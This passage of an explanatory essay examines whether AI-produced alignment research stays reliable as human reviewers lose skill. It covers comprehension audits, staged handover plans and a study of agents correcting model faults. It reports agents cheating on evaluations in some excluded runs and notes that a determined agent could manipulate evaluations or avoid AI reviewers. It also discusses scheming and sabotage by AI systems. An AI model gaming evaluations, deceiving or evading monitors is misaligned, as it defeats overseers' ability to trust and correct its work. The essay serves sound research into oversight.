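Some flaws would pass all nine procedures. The study that predicted high blood pressure partly from patients' use of blood-pressure drugs has such a flaw. Test data held by someone else would also list the drugs, and shuffling the labels would hide the problem. The baselines could use the same information, and every seed and any reimplementation would use it too. The frozen plan might name the drugs as an input. REFORMS has an item on whether each input is legitimate, but only someone who knows what the drugs are for can answer it correctly.

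A fixed procedure could at least show where to look, by removing each input in turn, retraining the model and measuring how much the accuracy falls. If accuracy falls sharply without one input, a person should examine that input. But removing a legitimate input may also cause a sharp fall, so the person still needs to understand the subject to judge whether the input is legitimate.

Procedures usually cover flaws that somebody has already noticed. Nobody would think to test for repeated random numbers before learning that PyTorch's worker processes could produce them. Bainbridge made the same point about written procedures in industrial plants. Even a known kind of flaw can require diagnosis. For example, a score of 57% on shuffled labels shows that information is leaking, but someone still has to find out how it is leaking.

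A group that uses fixed procedures may still need fewer experts. Once one person has recognised a new flaw and written a test for it, software can run that test on every later experiment. The group's experts could then examine a random sample of projects without a checklist, looking for anything odd. But the group will have such experts only if some people still run experiments themselves.

### Asking people to explain their work

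Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test whether a company still has people who understand its research. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study the code, results and records before telling the team. The team must then attend a meeting at short notice, which leaves too little time to make up for a lack of understanding.

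The meeting resembles the oral examination for a doctorate and might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use software to find and display their work, but they can't use AI to analyse it or produce answers. At least one person must be able to answer for each important part, but nobody has to understand everything. The required depth depends on the topic.

| Required understanding | Topics |
|---|---|
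| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of the results |
| Limited understanding | The inner workings of the trained model and the causes of its behaviour |

The lowest level reflects the state of the field, since nobody can fully explain why large models behave as they do. Nuclear operators also have to pass examinations, but Bodkin and colleagues note that engineers understand the principles of a reactor much better than those of a large model.

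A team can pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. A team that fails must stop developing the work, and the company must pause every release that depends on that work, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gaps. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws the affected releases. Individuals face no punishment, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

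The auditors would examine only a sample. If teams would fail on 10% of a company's projects, 22 randomly chosen audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure:

1 − 0.90²² ≈ 0.90

If the failure rate were 5%, the same chance would require 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two full-time auditors for three months, taking about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's. Each audit would therefore take roughly 45 hours for the auditors and 7 for the company, not counting the work of giving auditors access and introducing them to the company. This is little time for a large company, but few people have both the expertise and the independence to be auditors. An auditor who depends on the company for income or access may also hesitate to fail a team.

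The proposal is weeks old, and nobody seems to have published a trial of it. Bodkin and colleagues say they have no real-world experience with the audits and that the grading rules need refinement. They expect people to check their work more carefully if they might have to explain it. Earlier experiments on accountability, with pilots and students, give mixed support for that expectation.

A team can also understand its work and still be wrong. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures, although the auditors should mention them in their recommendations. A team that could explain exactly how its model used blood-pressure drugs might therefore pass. The rules also require only familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nguyen and Africa rejected the agents' papers because of faults in these areas. Auditors with similar experience might notice such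 faults, but the company could still continue with the work.

The audits are better suited to finding out whether anyone could take over. If a team can't say how its code splits the data, it probably won't find the cause of a suspicious score. A follow-up question may also uncover a flaw that the automatic tests missed, as in Bodkin and colleagues' invented case of the unfinished runs.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found hardly any gaps, it could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were poor at detecting ignorance. To find out which, a company could test the audits on some teams that had written and run an experiment themselves and others that had only approved an agent's work, without telling the auditors which were which. If both groups received similar grades, the company could compare how well the two groups found an error planted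 in the same experiments.

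## Can AI-produced alignment research be relied on if its reviewers lose skill?

A missed flaw matters most when the experiment is supposed to show that an AI system is safe. In automated alignment research, AI agents do most of the work. A company might use their results to decide whether to release its next model, and wrong results could lead it to release a dangerous system it believes is safe. Several researchers have proposed handing this work to AI in stages, and their plans differ in what people would still have to judge.

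### Plans for handing over the research

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out the basic plan in *alignment mvp* (2022). People would build an AI system aligned well enough to help with research on aligning more capable systems, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Leike thinks evaluating an idea is easier than coming up with one, so he imagined people picking the best of 100 or even a million suggestions. He added that if people can't recognise a good proposal even with AI help, they won't adopt good proposals from other people either.

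In 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever to pursue a version of this plan. According to episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), the team hoped to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that we should aim for AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the top human experts. He would start with research that people can check by experiment, then use that AI to improve methods for checking the rest. People would keep evaluating the work but might step in only when they saw a problem. Where they could no longer judge a result directly, they would have to judge the system that produced it, for example by studying whether good behaviour on tasks they can check carries over to harder ones.

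Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the same year about when human oversight stops making much difference. He imagined agents completing 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day while a person approves their work. Reviewing each task for ten minutes would take about 1,670 hours a day, which would require more than 200 people working eight-hour days. Clymer concluded that the person approving the work would be a rubber stamp. Before that point, a company should therefore establish that the agents are more capable and more trustworthy than the people they replace. It could, for instance, remove a year of AI safety research from the training data and see whether the agents rediscover its results.

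*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a more gradual handover. People keep the tasks that AI does badly, such as strategic decisions, until later systems can take them over. Redwood would hand full control only to systems slightly above the minimum ability required, because more capable systems are harder to oversee and more likely to deceive people. It also warns that a rushed handover would be very risky.

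| Plan | What AI does | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Suggests and pursues many research ideas | Recognise the good ones |
| Carlsmith | Works at the level of top experts, first on experiments | Judge results, then judge how far to trust the system where they can't check results |
| Clymer | Does most of the research without effective oversight | Decide beforehand whether the agents are ready |
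| Redwood Research | Takes over one kind of task after another | Do what AI does badly and decide when to hand over more |

Leike's and Carlsmith's plans need skilled reviewers for as long as people judge the results, while Clymer's needs them above all for one decision, whether to replace people with agents. But Clymer compares the agents with the people they would replace, so if those people have lost skill, the agents can meet his standard without having improved. Less skilled people would also be worse at judging whether the agents had met it. He suggests that people could sample the agents' logs to check whether the agents had considered a particular objection, but someone has to know enough to think of the objection.

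### Which research people can evaluate

Carlsmith's optimism is mainly about experiments. He divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it. The easiest to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty. In the second, which he calls normal science, researchers run experiments, interpret the results and test predictions based on their interpretation. He thinks much of alignment research is of this second kind, and that people have a good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology.

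Alignment researchers also have some advantages over other scientists. They can repeat experiments quickly, and they can inspect or change any part of a model, which a neuroscientist can't do with a brain. Companies want AI to do other kinds of science, such as finding cures for cancer, so they have a commercial reason to learn how to evaluate its work.

But normal science can take a long time to correct an error. The faulty assumption in brain-scan software, for example, lasted about 20 years. A company that releases several models a year may act on a flawed alignment study long before anyone discovers the flaw.

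Carlsmith is less confident about the third kind, conceptual research, which neither experiments nor mathematical proofs can settle in time. Examples include working out how a future system might become dangerous before anyone can build it, and deciding whether a collection of results adds up to a good argument for safety. People can only think and argue about such questions, and he considers their record of doing so in philosophy, politics and forecasting weak. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that astronomers could check.

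He expects a safe path to superintelligence to require some conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level AI researchers without major conceptual advances. Those researchers could then help test ways of evaluating conceptual work. For instance, they could insert deliberate errors into philosophical arguments and measure how many an oversight method catches.

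Such a test would work better for mistakes in an argument than for gaps in it. A person can usually tell whether a missing consideration matters once an AI points it out, but can't easily confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith also treats deliberate sabotage by the agents as a separate problem, one that would make their research much harder to evaluate.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

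*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested agents on the easiest of Carlsmith's three kinds of research. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models. Four were faults of honesty: deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, making claims that a source doesn't support and concealing uncertainty. The other six were giving in to disguised harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, social bias, violating privacy and exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal instead of doing what the user wants.

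Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier methods, proposed a new method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. They could see each other's results and build on each other's code. Each score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that training had closed, much like the "performance gap recovered" metric used by Wen and colleagues.

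If the original model scores 60% and the trained model 80%, the method has closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero overall, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. They also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

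For each fault, the team hid one further benchmark from the agents. On these held-out benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the original model for all ten faults. The team then ran two more tests on whichever leading method for each fault had the best held-out score. The improvement carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The chosen methods also beat the original models for almost every fault when tested with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model in adversarial situations over several turns of conversation.

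Petri is a cleaner test of behaviour than the held-out benchmarks, because the team had already used those benchmarks to choose between methods. Using a variety of benchmarks also mattered, since the result did not generalise when agents tried to improve only one.

In an early trial on a much larger model, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This resembles the staged plans, in which each system helps to align a stronger successor. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agents were trying to improve their scores on Petri in this trial, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The unfinished model had also received some alignment training before the trial.

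### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. Chen's team implemented the ideas and ran each with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

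The team acknowledges that the comparison was unequal. The researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise their methods after each score. The agents' best result was also the highest of about 150, whereas the researchers submitted about four ideas per fault. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high by luck alone, compared with about 1.0 for four methods.

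The participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. A fairer test would let people see their scores and revise their methods with the same computing budget as the agents. The team suggests that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people then refine those methods.

The team also started 30 sets of runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas brought no improvement, which suggests that agents may not need an expert to tell them where to start on a problem with good benchmarks. The result doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both groups had read the same research literature. The comparison also doesn't test how well experts review the results.

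### Safeguards and excluded runs

The agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many for people to check by rerunning them, so the team relied on fixed procedures and AI reviewers. Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and settings, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. One AI reviewer read the code to check that the method used no benchmark data and did not copy a more capable model's answers. Another checked that the code matched the paper. If the agent changed the code, the agent had to get approval again. A separate evaluator did the scoring, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the held-out data.

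Afterwards, an AI reviewer searched the trace logs for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 examined the suspicious cases. The team excluded 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%). One of these had reached the top three for its fault, but none had produced a method the team reported as its best.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the AI reviewers found. If they caught half of it, the true share would be about 4.9%. The same model powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so it may have overlooked some of the same things. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could manipulate an evaluation.

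Once these safeguards were in place, checking a method took little human skill. But people had needed judgement to choose benchmarks that represented each fault, find a held-out benchmark different enough to be informative, and decide what counted as cheating. The team also warns that benchmarks are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and says it did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training. Agents also cannot improve a score for a fault that nobody has noticed.

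### How errors could pass without sabotage

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that research without such clear measures poses the greatest difficulty. They consider a sequence of AI systems, each of which helps people align the next. People and agents combine their research into an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the company uses the system, including for research on its successor.

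Relying on AI agents for alignment research could fail because the agents sabotage it, or because nobody finds a way to align the next system, though in that case people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues focus on a third possibility, in which the agents are not scheming but their research contains errors that nobody notices, so everyone wrongly believes the next system is safe.

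Their argument begins with tasks that have no clear test of success and that people tend to judge wrongly, such as deciding what an experiment shows. Researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes like honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a network's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these reveal about the system a company wants to release.

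If people judge alignment research badly, agents trained on their approval will learn to make the same mistakes. Reviewers with the same wrong ideas will then approve the results. This can happen even if no agent intends to deceive.

Another difficult task is combining studies whose errors may be related. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a system isn't scheming but depend on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose people start with a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If the papers provide only as much evidence as one because they share an assumption, the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability is 33%.

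People doing alignment research by themselves also face these problems. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors in agents' research to be harder to find:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming.
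- Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may hurry, and connections between studies become harder to see.
- Some future arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all.

In most sciences, people can discover mistakes late and still correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But if people discover an error in alignment research only after releasing a scheming system, they may not get a chance to fix it.

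The risk would grow as people handed over more of the judgement. In the early stages, people choose the goals and decide what the evidence means. Later, agents propose new measures of alignment and write the safety assessments, while people review the work much as a funder reviews the research it supports. A flaw in an agent's measure could then affect every study that uses it.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why undetected errors could occur but don't estimate how common they would be. They acknowledge that many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch. The ten-fault study doesn't contradict them, because by design it excluded the tasks they worry about most.

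### What deskilling would add

The argument about undetected errors doesn't depend on deskilling, because even reviewers who had kept all their skills could approve research that people are bad at evaluating. The claim that reviewers also lose skill is a separate premise, and the evidence for it comes from other occupations.

The table shows what a loss of reviewer skill would mean for a hypothetical set of 100 alignment studies produced by agents, 20 of them flawed. It compares reviewers who detect 70% of the flawed studies with reviewers who detect 30%, and assumes that neither group ever rejects a sound study.

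| Outcome | 70% detection rate | 30% detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed studies rejected | 14 | 6 |
| Flawed studies accepted | 6 | 14 |
| Sound studies accepted | 80 | 80 |
| All studies accepted | 86 | 94 |
| Flawed share of accepted studies | 7.0% | 14.9% |

The less skilled reviewers accept more than twice as many flawed studies. They also accept more studies in total, so a company that measured progress by the number of accepted studies would think its research was going better. Better agents could make up for the loss of skill. If the agents produced about eight flawed studies instead of 20, reviewers who catch 30% of them would accept no more than six on average.

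Leike's proposal to pick the best of many ideas would also work less well if reviewers lost skill. Suppose reviewers rate 100 ideas, and the ideas' true quality and the rating errors follow bell curves of the same width. The idea they rate highest will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. If their errors become twice as large, this falls to about 1.1, so choosing among many ideas still helps, but less.

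Shared flaws are more dangerous than unrelated ones. If the 20 flawed studies have unrelated flaws, reviewers with a 30% detection rate will almost certainly catch at least one, since the chance that all 20 pass is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. But if all 20 have the same flaw, reviewers might recognise it either every time or never. In that case, if their chance of recognising it falls from 70% to 30%, the chance that all 20 pass rises from 30% to 70%.

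The average number of flawed studies accepted is still 6 in the first case and 14 in the second. But when reviewers fail to recognise the flaw, they accept all 100 studies and see no sign that anything is wrong. If the flaw pushes every result in the same direction, the 20 flawed studies will also seem to confirm each other. Unrelated flaws are more likely to produce contradictions that prompt someone to investigate.

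Agents tend to choose similar approaches. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing agreement with users' false beliefs trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95% of the methods for reducing power seeking used one family of techniques. These approaches worked on the tests, but if one of them had a hidden weakness, nearly all the methods for that fault would share it.

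Deskilling could also make reviewers more alike. If everyone in a group has stopped running a certain kind of experiment, they may all lose the knowledge needed to spot its typical flaws, and a second reviewer would catch little that the first missed.

### Where benchmarks, AI reviewers and human researchers can help

This concern has good replies, but they apply to different parts of alignment research. One is that benchmarks can replace a reviewer's judgement, and another is that AI reviewers may improve faster than human reviewers lose skill. A third is that people make many errors in their own research, so handing it to AI need not make it worse.

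| Part of the research | Can benchmarks replace judgement? | Can AI reviewers make up for lost skill? | How well do people do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code and analysing data | Partly, through tests with known answers | Largely, if they reliably find planted errors | They miss many errors |
| Reducing a fault that has good benchmarks | Mostly | Largely | Their one-shot ideas did worse than the agents' best methods |
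| Deciding what a benchmark shows about real use | No | Uncertain | They can hold a wrong view for years |
| Finding faults that have no benchmark | No | They can suggest faults but can't show that none are missing | They often disagree |
| Combining studies into a judgement about safety | No | Uncertain, since AI systems may share errors | They may overlook shared assumptions |

For faults that people already know how to measure, benchmarks are the strongest reply to the concern that reviewers will lose skill. A reviewer who has forgotten how to write training code can still see whether a model improved on a test that the agents never saw. But passing the test is evidence of safety only if someone has good reason to think that models that pass it also behave well in real use, and repeating the test can't supply that reason. People could also lose the ability to design good benchmarks if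 they leave that work to agents.

AI reviewers cover more of the research and can find faults in code and reasoning that a benchmark score doesn't reveal. They have improved quickly at finding bugs, and they could offset even a large loss of human skill. In the example with 100 studies, suppose an AI reviewer detects 70% of the flawed studies and a person detects 30%. If their misses are independent, together they detect 79% and leave about four flawed studies. Even if the person finds nothing that the AI reviewer misses, six flawed studies remain, the same number that the skilled reviewers left on their own.

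This works only if the AI reviewer's detection rate is really 70% for the kind of flaw in question. A group can measure that rate for code by planting errors, but measuring it is much harder when experts can't agree on the right answer. One way to use AI for oversight is to break a difficult judgement into smaller questions that a person can answer. Bowkis and colleagues think this could help, but point out that some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, and that existing methods don't handle related errors well when combining the answers.

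They suggest an experiment that could also show how much human skill matters. Researchers would choose tasks that are easy for experts to judge but hard for other people, and measure how much different kinds of AI assistance improve non-experts' judgements. If non-experts with AI assistance did almost as well as experts, deskilling would be less of a threat to this kind of work. To test deskilling more directly, researchers could add a group of former experts who had delegated such work to agents for several years.

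The third reply applies to every part of the research, because people make errors in all of them. Clymer argues that agents should be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, and that those people may be careless or even malicious. Human researchers are also slow, and Carlsmith worries that if agents speed up work on AI capabilities while only people work on alignment, the people won't have enough time unless companies or governments hold back development. Refusing to automate alignment research would therefore also be dangerous.

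How human-led research compares with agent-led research depends partly on how a company uses the results. Suppose that people produce 20 studies in the time agents take to produce 100, that 20% of each group's studies are flawed, and that reviewers catch 70% of the flawed ones. On average, reviewers would accept about one flawed study by people and six by agents, but 7% of the accepted studies would be flawed in both cases. If the company bases its decision on what most of the studies find, this share matters more, and the agents' larger output is useful. If one flawed study could lead the company to release a dangerous system, the number of flawed studies matters more.

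But this reply compares agents with people who keep their skills by doing research themselves. After several years of automation, a company may no longer have such people. Redwood Research expects people to fill in where the first AI systems are weak, and Carlsmith expects them to step in when something goes wrong. These people would have to take over the hardest parts of a job they had stopped practising, like the operators Bainbridge described.
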